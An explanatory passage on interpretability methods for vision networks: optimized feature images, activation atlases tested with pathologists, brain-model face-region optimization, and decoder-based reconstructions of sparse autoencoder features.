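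Fel and colleagues made Lens, a public viewer for directions in a ResNet-50. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it shows the most important directions as images optimized with MACO, along with the patches of photographs that best match each direction. The researchers included both to reduce the risk that visitors see only what they expect in the optimized image.

### Testing the images on pathologists

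Medical images are a harder test because even experts disagree about some real samples. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) applied both techniques to a vision transformer for microscope images of tissue. Four pathologists labelled both real scans and optimized images from nine tissue classes found in colorectal cancer samples.

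The researchers measured agreement between the pathologists with Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.75 for the scans and 0.31 for the images optimized for class outputs. If two pathologists would agree 20% of the time by chance, these values correspond to agreement of 80% and about 45%. The pathologists could still recognize fat, lymphocytes and tumour tissue fairly well. They often confused smooth muscle with the connective tissue around tumours, which has similar long, thin cells. With eleven types of cancer, agreement was lower for both kinds of image.

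Gustav and colleagues attribute much of the ambiguity to real similarities between tissues. These similarities explain why some classes are harder to identify than others, but not why agreement fell so far when the nine classes stayed the same. The optimized images must have lost or distorted information that pathologists use.

Agreement was higher for the tissue activation atlas (0.58), perhaps because its images reproduce averages of real activations. The comparison is inexact because the atlas shows a middle layer. For cancers, agreement on atlas images ranged from 0.82 for a few broad groups to 0.11 for eleven specific types.

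The researchers recommend treating the images as "exploratory summaries of learned patterns", not as causal explanations of a diagnosis. They point out that agreement among the four pathologists doesn't validate the model, since all of them could recognize a pattern the model doesn't rely on.

### Stronger than a real face

The experiment by Bladon and Bent on TRIBE v2, the model that predicts human brain activity, gives a sense of how extreme an optimized image can be. For each brain region, they raised the predicted activity there and lowered the average elsewhere, so that the image would not simply excite the whole brain. The table shows the predicted activity of the face-selective region, on a scale where 0 is the model's average:

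| Image | Predicted activity |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized image | 0.339 |

Bladon and Bent used only one photograph and one drawing, so the fourfold difference between the optimized image and the photograph might not hold for other faces. The values are also predictions that nobody tested by showing the images to people in a brain scanner.

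The optimized image contains eyes, a nose and a mouth, which correctly suggests that the region responds to faces. But some of the features that make the region respond so strongly to this image must be absent from the photograph, or much weaker in it. So not every detail of the optimized image is part of how the model represents a normal face.

Among the images for the face region, the most recognizable face did not have the highest predicted activity. Bladon and Bent recommend looking at the results of several random starts instead of choosing the one with the highest predicted activity. Adding colour raised the activity only from 0.339 to 0.343 and covered the face in fine texture.

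Optimized images don't always activate a unit more strongly than real ones. In the *VITAL* comparison, images from the 2017 method usually activated hidden units less than the 50 photographs that activated each unit most, out of more than a million. Bladon and Bent used a single portrait for comparison, and the two studies also used different regularizers and networks. An activation value therefore means little unless the reader knows which real images it was compared with.

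### Real patches and reconstructions

Many researchers who study sparse autoencoder features in vision networks now show the photographs or patches that activate a feature most, often with the active region marked, instead of optimizing images. Zhou and colleagues criticize this practice but accept its main advantage, that real images look natural and people can recognize what is in them. But when things always occur together, a patch can't show which of them activates the feature.

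Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found this problem in features for telling similar species apart. Two features can be active on the same part of the same birds, one for the presence of a pattern and the other for its density. The photographs that activate each feature most look nearly identical, and marking the active region doesn't help tell the features apart.

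Gu and colleagues therefore change one feature in a real photograph's activations and turn the result back into an image. If h is the list of activations for one patch of the photograph, z is how active the feature is there and w is the feature's direction, the new activations are

h_new = h + (γ − 1) · z · w

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. A decoder, a network trained to rebuild images from such activations, then generates an image from the result. If the spots on a bird become denser as γ rises but keep their colour, the feature probably represents density. Optimized images don't allow this comparison because they have no original image to be compared with.

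They chose this decoder over a diffusion model because the many denoising steps make it less certain that the feature caused a change in the picture. They also add only the change in the selected feature to the original activations, so that the sparse autoencoder's errors don't affect the rest of the image.

To test the method, they gave a language model different kinds of evidence about a feature and two new photographs that the vision network represents similarly. The language model had to say which one activates the feature more, and guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for DINOv3, from 1,000 features in each dataset:

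| Evidence | Photographs of birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Top photographs | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top photographs and reconstructions | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top photographs and weakly activating photographs | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Reconstructions helped slightly with birds, where features are easy to confuse, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet. Adding photographs that hardly activate the feature, as in the 2020 experiments on human participants, helped more in both cases and required no image generator.

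The decoder can also mislead, because it learned to draw realistic images. When a feature changes, the decoder may alter something else that usually changes with that feature. Gu and colleagues left optimized images out of their test and used a language model in place of people, so it remains unknown whether a person would learn more from a reconstruction than from a MACO or EnergyDPS image of the same feature.
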